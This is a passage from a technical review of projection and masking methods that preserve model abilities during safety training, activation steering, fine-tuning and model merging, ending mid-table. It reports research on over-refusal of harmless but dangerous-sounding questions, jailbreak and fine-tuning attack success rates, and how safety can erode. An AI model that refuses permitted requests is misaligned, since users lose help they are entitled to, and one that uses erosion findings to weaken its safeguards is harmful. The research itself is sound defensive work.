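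Fora's failure with weight directions and Subspace Tuning's success with them are compatible. Zhou and Xie's weight-based version protected 100 directions, at most about a tenth of those in each matrix. In a test on finance, general ability improved steadily as Chavan and colleagues raised the protected share from 10% to 99%. Weight directions may therefore work poorly for picking out a few directions for one ability but well when a developer protects almost all of them. Neither team compared 99% weight protection with activation-based protection in the same model, so it is unclear which source preserves more for the same amount of new learning.

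## Null-space constraints in safety training

Activation-based protection suits safety training because developers already have large collections of dangerous and harmless prompts to use as calibration sets. Some use it to protect a model's general ability while teaching the model to refuse dangerous requests. Others use it to protect the refusals a model has already learned while fine-tuning the model for an ordinary task, such as mathematics.

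### Training refusals while protecting general ability

Safety training can make a model worse at other things, a cost that researchers call the alignment tax. In *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, Niu, Xiao and colleagues try to avoid it by adding a projector to reinforcement learning. For each prompt in a safety dataset, the model writes several answers, and a separate classifier scores how safe they are. Training then makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. This much is a standard algorithm called GRPO. Their method, NSPO, changes it in two ways:

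- It replaces each layer's gradient G with GP, where P removes the directions that general tasks use.
- It drops the usual penalty for moving away from the original model, because that penalty pulls the model back towards its less safe answers.

The team computed P from 1,000 examples of common-sense instructions, mathematics and programming. They protected every direction with an eigenvalue above 0.0005, an absolute cutoff like AlphaEdit's. After training on 11,000 safety prompts, the results were as follows. The first two rows give the share of dangerous prompts that drew a harmful answer, so lower is better:

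| Test | Llama 3 8B: before | Llama 3 8B: after | Qwen2.5-7B: before | Qwen2.5-7B: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 7.50% | 0.18% | 13.83% | 0.50% |
| SORRY-Bench | 34.15% | 16.81% | 41.88% | 19.54% |
| MMLU (broad knowledge) | 63.79% | 63.64% | 71.71% | 71.74% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 75.44% | 76.42% | 81.65% | 81.96% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 13.37% | 13.43% | 24.07% | 24.05% |
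| AlpacaEval (following instructions) | 96.15% | 93.23% | 94.35% | 94.33% |

Training Llama 3 on pairs of safe and unsafe answers instead gave a slightly better SORRY-Bench score, 14.83%, but cut its GSM8K accuracy to 62.55%. GRPO without its penalty is the most informative comparison because it differs from NSPO only in lacking the projector. This version of GRPO made the models safe but considerably reduced their general ability. Adding the penalty preserved general ability but lost much of the safety gain.

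Scores changed by at most 1.2 points on MMLU, on a set of graduate-level questions and on a set of olympiad problems, all of which came from sources outside the calibration data. The largest loss, 2.9 points for Llama 3, was on AlpacaEval. Poor coverage is an unlikely explanation for that loss, because AlpacaEval resembles part of the calibration set. None of the general tests checked whether the models had begun to refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous.

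The cutoff and the size of the calibration set both affect the balance between safety and general ability. When Niu and colleagues increased the set from 500 to 2,000 examples, general ability improved but safety declined, because the larger set left less room for safety updates. Lowering the cutoff, which protects more directions, had the same effect.

NSPO projects the gradient before the optimiser processes it, so an optimiser such as Adam can turn the step back towards protected directions. Adam-NSCL and Subspace Tuning avoid this by projecting the optimiser's output.

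*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) follows Orthogonal Gradient Descent instead, removing from each safety step any component along the gradients of general tasks. The method recomputes those gradients at regular intervals, but the protection still becomes less accurate as the steps get larger.

### AlphaSteer: changing activations instead of weights

Activation steering changes a model's activations while it runs, without changing its weights. To make a model refuse, the usual method adds a fixed vector r to the activations in certain layers, where r is the difference between the model's average activation on prompts it refuses and its average on prompts it answers. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025) found in *AlphaSteer* that adding r on every prompt made Llama 3.1 8B refuse all the attacks in their main test. But the model then answered only 4% of harmless questions that sound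 dangerous, down from 92%.

AlphaSteer makes the added vector depend on the activation h:

h ← h + λΔh,

where Δ is a square matrix and λ sets the strength of the steering. The aim is for Δh to be zero on harmless prompts and close to r on dangerous ones.

AlphaSteer changes an activation h to h + λΔh, which equals (I + λΔ)h. This is equivalent to inserting a linear layer whose weights are the identity matrix I, so that it copies its input, and then adding the edit D = λΔ to those weights. Harmless prompts are unaffected when Dh = 0 for their activations, which is the same condition as Dx = 0 for a weight edit.

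The calculation also resembles AlphaEdit's. Let the columns of H be activations from dangerous prompts, and let every column of R be r. AlphaSteer sets Δ = MP, where P is the projector for harmless prompts, and chooses M to minimise

‖MPH − R‖² + α‖MP‖².

The dangerous activations take the place of new keys, and the refusal vector is the wanted change for all of them.

Suppose the calibration set contains one harmless activation, (3, 4), and one dangerous activation, (5, 0). Projecting (5, 0) away from (3, 4) gives (3.2, −2.4), which has a squared length of 16. Without the size penalty, the solution is Δ = r(3.2, −2.4)/16. This maps the dangerous activation to exactly r and the harmless one to (9.6 − 9.6)/16 = 0 times r. But it maps a new harmless prompt's activation, (4, 3), to (12.8 − 7.2)/16 = 0.35 times r, and raising λ pushes that prompt further towards refusal.

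Sheng and colleagues therefore used a large calibration set, with about 14,000 harmless prompts and 2,000 dangerous ones. They protected the strongest 40% of directions by count, or 1,638 of 4,096 in Llama 3.1. To test safety, they used seven kinds of jailbreak, which are prompts that disguise a dangerous request to get past a model's refusals. The general score averages two mathematics tests, AlpacaEval and the share of harmless but dangerous-sounding questions that the model answers:

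| Model | Attacks refused: before | Attacks refused: fixed vector | Attacks refused: AlphaSteer | General score: before | General score: fixed vector | General score: AlphaSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49% | 100% | 92% | 67.1 | 29.1 | 67.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21% | 100% | 97% | 77.6 | 19.7 | 75.9 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 25% | 99% | 98% | 63.8 | 2.4 | 62.4 |

AlphaSteer kept nearly all the safety benefit of the fixed vector and avoided the damage that vector did to general ability. Differences of a few points on the mathematics tests mean little because each test had only 100 questions.

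The training data contained none of the seven kinds of attack, so the safety results extend beyond it. When an attacker with full access to the steered Llama model optimised prompts against it, the model still refused 95.5% of prompts, compared with 57.5% without steering. But the results can depend sharply on the steering strength λ. Against three variants of an attack that scrambles the text, the model refused at most 15% of prompts at λ = 0.4 and at least 84% at λ = 0.5.

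The models also kept most of their general ability on some prompts unlike those in the calibration set. When Sheng and colleagues removed all mathematics from the set, GSM8K accuracy stayed at 84% for Llama 3.1 and fell from 95% to 91% for Qwen2.5. On average, 92% of the energy of a mathematics activation still lay in the protected subspace, compared with 97% when the set included mathematics. Shrinking the whole set to 3,000 prompts did much more damage, lowering Llama's general score from 67.3 to 52.9.

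*Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) reports less favourable results for AlphaSteer. Its own method, which adjusts the steering strength at each token, achieved a better trade-off on all three models tested, and AlphaSteer performed particularly poorly on Qwen2.5-7B. Sheng and colleagues did not test reasoning models or models with more than nine billion parameters.

### Fine-tuning without losing refusals

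Edits that have nothing to do with safety can disrupt a model's refusals, as thousands of AlphaEdit edits did to Llama 3. To prevent this during fine-tuning, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, protect the activations that dangerous prompts produce. Their method, GuardSpace, builds on LoRA, which freezes the original weights W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is the weight edit. GuardSpace inserts a projector so that the layer computes

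(W′ + BAP)x,

where W′ is a frozen matrix close to W. Because the projector is part of the layer itself, training B and A cannot change the layer's response to protected activations, whichever optimiser the developer uses.

GuardSpace also initializes B and A by decomposing WC, where C is the matrix XXᵀ for dangerous prompts, and using the 128 components with the smallest singular values. These are the parts of W that contribute least to the layer's response to dangerous prompts. Setting W′ = W − BAP at the start leaves the model's initial behaviour unchanged.

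Zhang and colleagues built the projector using 520 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings that can lead models to produce offensive text. They describe the free directions as those with an eigenvalue of exactly zero, but such directions are rare in practice, so their code presumably treats very small eigenvalues as zero.

They fine-tuned three models on GSM8K, with harmful examples making up a tenth of the training data. A classifier then judged the models' answers to malicious prompts that were not in the training data:

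| Model | Harmful answers: before | Harmful answers: LoRA | Harmful answers: GuardSpace | GSM8K accuracy: before | GSM8K accuracy: LoRA | GSM8K accuracy: GuardSpace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.4% | 56.0% | 3.6% | 13.8% | 23.8% | 28.0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 4.8% | 30.0% | 3.2% | 49.0% | 66.4% | 65.4% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 2.0% | 50.0% | 2.8% | 77.2% | 69.8% | 70.2% |

The projector accounts for nearly all of the protection. Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 52.0% of the prompts without it, and to 5.2% with the projector and LoRA's usual starting values. When the training data contained no harmful examples, LoRA raised Llama 2's rate of harmful answers from 2.4% to 8.8%, while GuardSpace raised it to 2.8%. Most of the increase in harmful answers in the table therefore came from the harmful training examples.

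The source of the calibration prompts made little difference. Direct requests for dangerous help worked about as well as the toxic sentence openings, which suggests that the protected directions are not specific to dangerous requests. The number of prompts mattered more. The harmful share was 24.8% with 120 prompts and settled between 4% and 6% with more than 220.

These experiments measure ability only by accuracy on the task each model was learning, so they don't show whether GuardSpace preserved the models' other skills. General-purpose methods such as Subspace Tuning are designed to protect those skills.

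*SaLoRA* (2025) restricts the edit's outputs rather than its inputs. According to Zhang and colleagues, it projects the output of the trained matrices away from features that the original model uses for safety. Dangerous prompts can still trigger a change, but not along those output directions.

*Gradient Immunity* (2026) uses null-space ideas to defend a released model against deliberate attempts to fine-tune it for harm. In six test settings, the attack success rate stayed at its original level of 1 to 7%. These results are better evidence for a threshold gate than for projection, because the version that produced them blocks training updates with such a gate, calibrated on harmful examples.

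### Looking for safety in the weights

SafeLoRA, which needs no prompts, defines a safety subspace from the difference between a model's weights before and after safety and instruction training. If a layer's fine-tuning edit differs too much from its projection onto this subspace, SafeLoRA replaces the edit with the projection.

*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins et al., 2026) independently tested SafeLoRA on four models and found mixed results. After training on science questions, the safest SafeLoRA version of Llama 3.2 1B gave fewer harmful answers than the LoRA version (6.0% against 10.8%) but was less accurate (46% against 55%). Qwen3-8B did worse with SafeLoRA on both harmful answers (6.6% against 5.7%) and accuracy (68% against 78%). On GSM8K, SafeLoRA improved both measures for Qwen3-4B.

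The study also shows that safety scores can be unreliable. After training on multiple-choice questions, some models answered dangerous prompts with a single letter, and the safety classifier marked many of these meaningless replies as harmful. The same problem could affect GuardSpace's tests on classifying film reviews and news articles. Scores can also depend on which dangerous prompts are used. After training on GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B appeared safer than the original model on one set and less safe on another.

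Other work questions whether safety has a separate place in the weights. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) compared weight changes from safety tuning with those from other fine-tuning and found no distinct subspace. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) fine-tuned a model on the 100 harmless examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety. Attacks then succeeded 54.2% of the time, compared with 83.0% after training on 100 random examples, so avoiding conflict reduced the damage but did not prevent it. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) suggests this may happen because training steps begin at right angles to the weight directions that safety depends on and then curve into them.

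GuardSpace is less vulnerable to these problems because BAPx = 0 holds for edits of any size, and the method does not need a separate safety subspace in the weights. It only requires that the model can learn the new task outside the directions spanned by the activations of dangerous prompts.

### BARRIER: a penalty over regions

BARRIER (Miksa, Krukowski and colleagues, 2026) removes an unwanted concept from a trained model and protects the rest with a penalty instead of a projector. In each chosen layer, it collects activations for the unwanted concept, subtracts their average, and finds the directions along which they vary most. Along each direction, it marks the range that contains the middle 90% of these activations. These ranges form a box, and BARRIER does not directly penalise changes inside it. On either side is a protected box, whose outer edge depends on the activations of both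 unwanted and ordinary content.

BARRIER then uses interval arithmetic, which calculates with ranges of numbers, to limit how much the edit changes the layer's output anywhere in a protected box. Suppose there is one direction, the protected range runs from 2 to 5, and the edit changes the output by 0.1 per unit, so the change lies between 0.2 and 0.5. The penalty adds the squares of these two values, 0.04 + 0.25 = 0.29, and the squared change at any point in the range is no larger than that. Further terms penalise changes to the output for the average activation, and changes along the remaining directions in proportion to their energy.

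A linear edit cannot be large inside the box and small outside it. If the unwanted range in the example runs from −2 to 2, the edit changes the output in that range by at most 0.2, which is less than it does almost anywhere in the protected range. Miksa and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty also limits how much the edit can change to remove the concept, and the developer has to set the penalty's strength accordingly. A projector would protect every point along the direction exactly, but would allow no edit along it.

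The main experiments removed nudity from two image generators. The team calibrated BARRIER on 800 unsafe and 800 safe images made from a single pair of prompts, then tested it on 4,703 varied prompts and on ordinary image captions. FID measures how far the generated images differ statistically from real ones, and CLIP measures how well they match their captions:

| Model | Nudity detections: before | Nudity detections: after | FID (lower is better): before | FID: after | CLIP (higher is better): before | CLIP: after |
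|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 743 | 17 | 14.10 | 16.61 | 31.34 | 30.39 |
| Flux.1 dev | 605 | 171 | 21.32 | 31.11 | 30.87 | 30.84 |

The images still matched their captions, but the rise in FID, especially on Flux, suggests that ordinary images looked noticeably different. On Stable Diffusion, the competing method GLoCE left only 8 detections and had a better FID of 13.39. BARRIER had fewer side effects on an image classifier, where it edited only the final layer. Accuracy on the removed class fell to zero, while test accuracy on the other classes was 90.29%, compared with 90.24% before the edit.

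BARRIER's bound applies to a layer's response to protected activations and does not guarantee that the unwanted concept is gone. In tests on Stable Diffusion, three kinds of attack recovered nudity in 14% to 38% of attempts, compared with at least 90% for the original model.

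## CRANE: merging two models with a sigmoid mask

Most of the safety methods use a projector or penalty to restrict an edit while training produces it. In a merge, the edit already exists, and the developer has to decide how much of it to apply. CRANE sets that amount partly with a smooth mask computed from the activations a coding assistant produces when formatting its output.

Zhu and colleagues, at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute and IBM Research, merged two versions of the language model Qwen3-30B-A3B. The Instruct version answers directly and uses tools in a disciplined way. The Thinking version, which reasons at length before answering, is better at planning and recovering from errors, but as a coding agent it often deliberates too long. In one JavaScript exercise, the Instruct model searched the files 14 times in a row with an empty search pattern and never edited the code. The Thinking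 model wrote 47,000 characters of reasoning, and its revisions raised the number of failing tests from one to eight before time ran out. The merged model read the code and the tests, made one edit and passed.

On the project's website, Zhu and colleagues explain that they wanted an improved Instruct model, not an average of the two.

### Choosing how much of the difference to add

For each weight matrix, the raw edit is the difference between the two models' weights, δ = W_Thinking − W_Instruct. CRANE's first stage sets the small entries of δ to zero, treating them as noise.

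The second stage, called the Conservative Taylor Gate, decides how strongly to apply the edit in each part of the network. It uses 36 prompts that call for reasoning, with answers from the Thinking model, and 16 that call for tools, with answers from the Instruct model. For each set, the program computes the gradient of the loss at the Instruct model's weights. If these gradients are g_R and g_A for a particular weight, a small step along δ lowers the two losses in proportion to

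s_R = −g_R δ and s_A = −g_A δ.

The weight's score is the smaller of these values if both are positive, and zero otherwise. Suppose δ is 0.2, the reasoning gradient is −0.5 and the tool gradient is −0.1. The two values are then 0.1 and 0.02, so the score is 0.02. If the tool gradient were +0.1, the step would make tool use worse and the score would be zero.

The program adds up the scores within each block, such as the attention weights of one layer, and converts the totals into about 200 multipliers. Each multiplier applies to a whole block, so a weight that scored zero can still change. A global factor α, set to 0.25 for this model, then scales the entire edit. On average, attention weights received 1.79 times as much of the edit as feed-forward weights, and normalisation parameters received almost none.

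### Graduated Sigmoidal Projection

The third stage removes most of the edit along the directions that the model uses for formatting:

1. Collect 430 traces of the Instruct model at work and mark the format tokens in them. These include the markers that separate turns in a conversation, the markers around tool calls, and the syntax of JSON, the notation for a tool's arguments.
2. Extend each mark to the two tokens before it and the two after it, because the activations there also depend on the format.
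3. Run the Instruct model on the traces and record the activations that enter each weight matrix at the marked positions.
4. Stack these activations and compute the singular value decomposition, which gives directions uᵢ with singular values sᵢ.
5. Divide each singular value by the largest to get the direction's amplitude, aᵢ = sᵢ/s_max.
6. Compute the protection weight wᵢ = 1/(1 + exp(−k(aᵢ − t))), with t = 0.03 and k about 153.
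7. Multiply the edit's component along each uᵢ by 1 − wᵢ, and add the result to the Instruct model's weights.

The formula in step 6 is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve. Zhu and colleagues set k = ln(99)/t, which makes the weight 0.01 at an amplitude of 0, 0.5 at t and 0.99 at 2t. Protection therefore rises from almost none to almost complete between amplitudes of 0 and 0.06.

Suppose a layer's protected activations have singular values of 100, 6, 3 and 1, and the edit has size 1 along each direction:

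| Singular value | Amplitude | Protection weight | Edit that survives | Squared leakage without the mask | Squared leakage with the mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 10,000 | 0.00 |
| 6 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 36 | 0.004 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 9 | 2.25 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 1 | 0.91 |

The mask cuts the total squared leakage from 10,046 to about 3.2, and the edit keeps nearly all of its strength along the weakest direction.

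This setting is strict, because an amplitude of 0.03 corresponds to 0.09% of the strongest direction's energy. The mask removes at least 99% of the edit along any direction with more than 0.36% of that energy. The smooth part of the curve affects only very weak directions, so how much it matters in practice depends on how many of them a layer has.

A single dominant direction can also weaken the protection of all the others. If the largest singular value in the example were 200 instead of 100, the direction with a singular value of 6 would have an amplitude of 0.03 and keep half of the edit, even though its own energy had not changed.

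The mask covers only weight matrices for which the program has collected matching activations. Qwen3 is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many feed-forward blocks, called experts. For the larger Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B, Zhu and colleagues list the attention layers and routers among the projected weights, but not the experts.

### Reasons for avoiding a hard cutoff

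Zhu and colleagues argue that a hard cutoff is unstable near the boundary, because a tiny change in a direction's amplitude can switch that direction from fully removed to fully kept. With the sigmoid, the result varies continuously with both the amplitude and the threshold. They also argue that partial attenuation suits coding agents' long sessions better.

The continuity argument is mathematically sound, but it doesn't show that the jump at a hard cutoff would make a merged model worse. The claim about long sessions needs an experiment, but no benchmark run, including those in the appendices, uses a hard mask. The only comparison with a hard mask is a diagnostic plot of how much of an edit each mask leaves in the protected directions at each depth of the network. It includes the sigmoid, masks with w = a² and w = a³, and a hard mask that protects a fixed number of the strongest directions.

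### Results with and without the projection

The main test, Roo-Eval, has 195 programming exercises in five languages, and each model attempts every exercise three times. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real issues from software projects. Terminal-Bench v2 has 89 long command-line tasks, with five attempts at each. The table gives the number of tasks solved:

| Model size | Test | Instruct | CRANE without projection | CRANE |
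|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30B | Roo-Eval, first attempt | 91 | 100 | 129 |
| 30B | SWE-bench Verified | 108 | 94 | 122 |
| 30B | Terminal-Bench, any of five attempts | 9 | 11 | 16 |
| 80B | Roo-Eval, first attempt | 142 | 152 | 159 |
| 80B | SWE-bench Verified | 168 | 175 | 180 |
| 80B | Terminal-Bench, any of five attempts | 20 | 19 | 27 |

On the 30B version of Roo-Eval, the Thinking model solved 68 exercises at the first attempt, and the best of the other merging methods solved 92. CRANE solved 112 without the gate, 118 without the magnitude threshold, and fewer than either without the projection. Counting only first attempts makes CRANE look slightly better than counting all three. Over all three attempts, it succeeded 62.9% of the time, compared with 52.8% without the projection and 48.2% for the Instruct model.

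On SWE-bench Verified, the unprotected 30B merge did worse than the Instruct model, partly because it submitted an empty solution for 116 of the 500 issues. Only 374 of its solutions completed grading, compared with 460 for the full method.

The projection made less difference at 80B. On Roo-Eval, the success rate over all attempts was 81.4% with it and 75.7% without it, and each version solved 176 exercises at least once. The five-issue difference on SWE-bench Verified could easily be due to chance. The 80B merge used a smaller α, 0.15, so there was probably less damage to prevent.

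Zhu and colleagues chose CRANE's settings on Roo-Eval, so the other two benchmarks are a fairer test. CRANE outperformed the Instruct model on both, but by smaller margins. The results depend heavily on α. On the 30B version of Roo-Eval, raising α from 0.25 to 0.30 reduced the number of exercises solved at the first attempt from 129 to 106, and raising it to 0.35 reduced the number to 77.

Merging takes less compute than training, at 25 minutes on one Nvidia H100 for the 30B models. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned the Instruct model on about 800 successful agent turns, which took 8 to 10 hours. The best of the three fine-tuned models solved 124 exercises in three attempts, about the same as the Instruct model's 125, while CRANE solved 162.

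### Stray format markers

Zhu and colleagues also counted how often the special markers for conversation turns and tool calls appeared in the model's visible text, where they don't belong. (They call this leakage, but it is different from leakage in a layer's outputs.) The results for the 30B models on Roo-Eval were:

| Version | Exercises with stray markers | Stray markers per 1,000 turns | Solved at first attempt |
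|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct | 0 | 0 | 91 |
| Thinking | 2 | 0.41 | 68 |
| CRANE, t = 0.003 | 2 | 0.06 | 123 |
| CRANE, t = 0.03 | 3 | 0.21 | 129 |
| CRANE, t = 0.3 | 26 | 7.25 | 102 |
| CRANE without projection | 118 | 89.10 | 100 |

Neither original model made this mistake often, so the unprotected merge introduced the problem. The merged model's most common error was writing the marker that opens a conversation turn, which it did 2,308 times.

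With t = 0.3, the number of exercises with stray markers fell from 118 to 26, but the model solved only two more exercises at the first attempt than without the projection. The stricter mask therefore probably also protects other behaviour that the marker count does not capture.

At 80B, the projection also reduced the number of Roo-Eval exercises with stray markers from 17 to 2. On Terminal-Bench, it reduced the rate of stray markers from 207 to 1.3 per 1,000 model calls at 30B, and from 4.9 to 1.1 at 80B.

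CRANE also produced fewer tool calls with invalid JSON than either original model. On Terminal-Bench at 30B, the rate was 8.5 per 1,000 calls, compared with 16.5 for Instruct and 17.0 for Thinking. There are no matching figures for CRANE without the projection, so the projection may not be the cause of this improvement.

### Protection, smoothness and the size of the edit

The ablation that removes the projection is good evidence that protecting the format directions helps, especially at 30B. But it only compares protection with no protection, so it cannot show that a smooth mask works better than a hard one. The runs with different thresholds cannot show this either, because the sigmoid's steepness is k = ln(99)/t, so lowering t protects more directions and also makes the transition narrower.

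Removing the projection in the ablation also makes the edit larger, moving the merged weights further from the Instruct model. The results for α show that too large an edit is harmful even with the projection, so some of the loss may come from the edit's size rather than its direction. Zhu and colleagues could have separated these effects by running an unprojected merge with a smaller α, or by applying the mask to random directions. The surge in stray markers suggests that direction matters, because we would expect damage along the format directions to cause format errors.

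The projection needs few examples. The 30B model solved 156 exercises in three attempts with 107 traces, 159 with 215, 162 with 430 and 153 with 860. Zhu and colleagues say this is because the same format patterns recur throughout the traces.

### RAIN-Merging: protecting the thinking format

*RAIN-Merging* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) merges in the opposite direction. It starts with a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and adds the instruction-following ability of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, because reasoning models often solve a problem but ignore the format or length the user asked for. The edit is the instruction-tuned model's weights minus its base model's weights.

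The behaviour to protect is the thinking format, in which the reasoning model puts its reasoning between an opening and a closing marker. If the model leaves out the closing marker, the reasoning can run into the answer and make it break a rule such as a length limit.

Huang and colleagues first compared the weight changes that turned base models into the reasoning model and the instruction-tuned model. The main directions of these changes were nearly orthogonal, with a similarity below 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. But simply adding the edit still made the merged model omit the closing marker in 6.4% of its responses, so the low overlap was not enough to protect the model's use of the marker.

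RAIN-Merging instead uses activations. It runs the reasoning model on 150 problems in mathematics, programming and science, and records the activations at the two markers, without a window around them. With X holding these activations as columns, the projector is

P = I − X(XᵀX)⁺Xᵀ,

where ⁺ denotes the pseudoinverse, which works even when the columns depend on one another. Two markers in each of 150 examples give only about 300 activations, while the layers have thousands of dimensions. An exact null space therefore exists, which is unusual for language models.

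The algorithm listing in the same paper replaces the pseudoinverse with (XᵀX + I)⁻¹. A direction with energy e then has protection weight e/(e + 1), which is the same smooth mask as in orthogonal weights modification with its constant set to 1. It is unclear which formula produced the results.

A second stage scales the edit separately for each attention head. It uses 365 examples to measure how strongly each head attends to the instructions while the model writes the parts of an answer that those instructions govern. Heads that also attend to the instructions while the model writes unrelated text receive less of the edit.

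The table gives average scores on four tests of instruction-following, and on tests of mathematics, science, code editing and creative writing:

| Version | Instruction-following | Reasoning and general ability |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned model | 52.9 | 43.3 |
| Reasoning model | 44.1 | 51.0 |
| Simple addition | 46.0 | 49.6 |
| RAIN-Merging without projection | 47.6 | 52.4 |
| RAIN-Merging without scaling | 46.6 | 54.9 |
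| RAIN-Merging | 48.1 | 55.6 |

The closing marker was missing from 6.4% of responses with simple addition and from none with RAIN-Merging. Simple addition has neither the projection nor the scaling, so this difference doesn't isolate the effect of the projection. The version without projection is a better baseline, and adding the projection to it raised the reasoning score by 3.2 points and the instruction-following score by 0.5.

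The merged model also reasoned better than the original reasoning model. Huang and colleagues suggest that following instructions more closely improves reasoning. When they enlarged the calibration set, reasoning improved but instruction-following gradually declined. Similarly, a larger calibration set left less room for safety training in NSPO.

Zhu and colleagues also tested a reproduction of RAIN-Merging on coding. On the first attempt, it solved 77 Roo-Eval exercises at 30B and 90 at 80B, far fewer than CRANE. This is weak evidence about the two masks, because the reproduction started from the Thinking model and protected that model's thinking format. At 30B, it generated almost as much text as the Thinking model and more than twice as much as CRANE, so its low score probably reflects that starting point.

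### Limitations of the two methods

CRANE needs two models with the same architecture and complementary strengths. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that if future Thinking models are already efficient and disciplined with tools, using one directly or merging more simply may work as well. The calibration prompts and traces must cover the tools the agent will use, and a developer must repeat the calibration if the tools or formats change substantially. The method is meant for structured tasks in which a program can identify the format tokens, not for free-form writing.

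The merged model can inherit weaknesses too. At 30B, the Thinking model solved only 13 of the 45 Java exercises at the first attempt. CRANE solved 24, fewer than the Instruct model's 27. It was also less consistent, solving 10 exercises in all three attempts compared with 19 for the Instruct model.

RAIN-Merging depends on visible thinking markers, so it may fail on models that hide their reasoning or use a different template. Huang and colleagues also warn that text outside the markers and safety-relevant behaviour may still drift, because the projection does not protect them.

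## Hard truncation and smooth masks compared

AlphaEdit's eigenvalue cutoff and CRANE's sigmoid both multiply an edit's component along each direction by a number between 0 and 1. Most other activation-based methods do the same, so we can compare all these masks by calculation. This is useful because hardly any experiments have compared the mask shapes directly.

### One formula for every mask

Let the columns of X be the protected activations, with directions uᵢ and singular values sᵢ. A mask turns the proposed edit D into an edit E that keeps the fraction 1 − wᵢ along each direction:

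Euᵢ = (1 − wᵢ)Duᵢ.

The total squared leakage is then

‖EX‖² = s₁²(1 − w₁)²‖Du₁‖² + s₂²(1 − w₂)²‖Du₂‖² + …

The mask multiplies each term of the leakage formula by (1 − wᵢ)². The methods differ in how they compute w from s:

| Mask | Protection weight w | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| Hard step | 1 above the cutoff, 0 below it | Gradient Projection Memory, Adam-NSCL, AlphaEdit |
| Ridge form | s²/(s² + c) | Orthogonal weights modification, conceptors |
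| Scaled gradient | (b + 1)s/(bs + s_max) for stored directions, 0 for the rest | Scaled Gradient Projection |
| Sigmoid | 1/(1 + exp(−k(s/s_max − t))) | CRANE |

Here s_max is the largest singular value, and b, c, k and t are constants that the developer chooses.

We can compare how strict these masks are by their midpoints, where w = 0.5. The ridge form reaches its midpoint at s = √c, the sigmoid at s = t × s_max, and the scaled-gradient formula at s = s_max/(b + 2). In their image tests, Saha and Roy set b to 1, 3 and 10, which puts the midpoint at 33%, 20% and 8% of the largest singular value. CRANE's midpoint is 3%, so it protects much weaker directions.

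### Deriving the ridge form

Orthogonal weights modification (OWM) multiplies each training step by a matrix that Shen and colleagues write, with the constant renamed c, as

P = I − X(XᵀX + cI)⁻¹Xᵀ.

Substituting the singular value decomposition X = UΣVᵀ gives XᵀX + cI = V(Σ² + cI)Vᵀ, and therefore

P = I − UΣ(Σ² + cI)⁻¹ΣUᵀ.

The matrix between U and Uᵀ is diagonal, with entries s²/(s² + c), so OWM uses the ridge form.

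A conceptor's weight is e/(e + α⁻²), where α is the aperture and e is the average energy. With n activations, e = s²/n, so the weight is

(s²/n)/(s²/n + α⁻²) = s²/(s² + nα⁻²).

Apolinario and colleagues give the formula in this second form for CODE-CL. It has the same shape as OWM's, with c = nα⁻².

The ridge form also solves a simple optimisation problem. Suppose a developer wants the final edit E to stay close to the proposed edit D while causing little leakage. One way to balance the two is to minimise

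‖E − D‖² + (1/c)‖EX‖².

Setting the derivative to zero gives E − D + (1/c)EXXᵀ = 0, so

E = cD(XXᵀ + cI)⁻¹.

Along uᵢ, this edit keeps the fraction c/(sᵢ² + c), which equals 1 − w for the ridge form. The developer chooses c, and a larger value keeps more of the edit but allows more leakage.

Hard truncation solves the same problem when each direction must be either kept or removed completely. Removing uᵢ adds ‖Duᵢ‖² to the objective and keeping it adds (sᵢ²/c)‖Duᵢ‖², so removal is better when sᵢ² is greater than c. Let r = sᵢ²/c. As a multiple of ‖Duᵢ‖², the direction adds min(1, r) under the hard mask and r/(1 + r) under the ridge form. The hard mask therefore adds at most twice as much as the ridge form, and it reaches that maximum only at the cutoff, where sᵢ² = c. When sᵢ² is ten times c or a tenth of c, the hard mask adds 10% more.

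Numerical analysts use the same two masks to solve least-squares problems in which some directions of the data are very weak. An exact solution divides by each singular value, which greatly magnifies any noise along the weak directions. Truncated singular value decomposition drops every direction whose singular value is below a cutoff. Tikhonov regularisation, which statisticians call ridge regression, penalises the size of the solution, which multiplies each component by s²/(s² + c). This factor is the share of each component that regression keeps but editing removes.

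The sigmoid would minimise this sum only if we replaced the penalty s²/c along each direction with w/(1 − w), which for the sigmoid is exp(k(s/s_max − t)). With CRANE's settings, this penalty is about 45,000 at a tenth of the largest singular value, compared with 11 for a ridge mask with the same midpoint. The sigmoid therefore penalises leakage along fairly strong directions far more heavily than its squared size would suggest.

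BetaEdit combines the hard step with the ridge form. AlphaEdit's formula limits the size of an edit in the free directions with a penalty λ₂, and BetaEdit adds a leakage penalty with strength λ₁. For a single new fact, this changes the divisor along each free direction from λ₂ to λ₂ + λ₁s². Apart from a factor shared by all the free directions, the edit keeps the fraction λ₂/(λ₂ + λ₁s²) along each one, which is a ridge mask with c = λ₂/λ₁.

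### A worked comparison

Suppose six directions have singular values of 1, 0.1, 0.05, 0.031, 0.029 and 0.01 relative to the largest. We give every mask a midpoint of 0.03, which means c = 0.0009 for the ridge form, k = 153 for the sigmoid and b = 31.3 for the scaled-gradient formula. To compare the formulas alone, we apply the scaled-gradient weights to all six directions, without an energy cutoff. The protection weights are:

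| Relative singular value | Hard step | Sigmoid | Ridge form | Scaled gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
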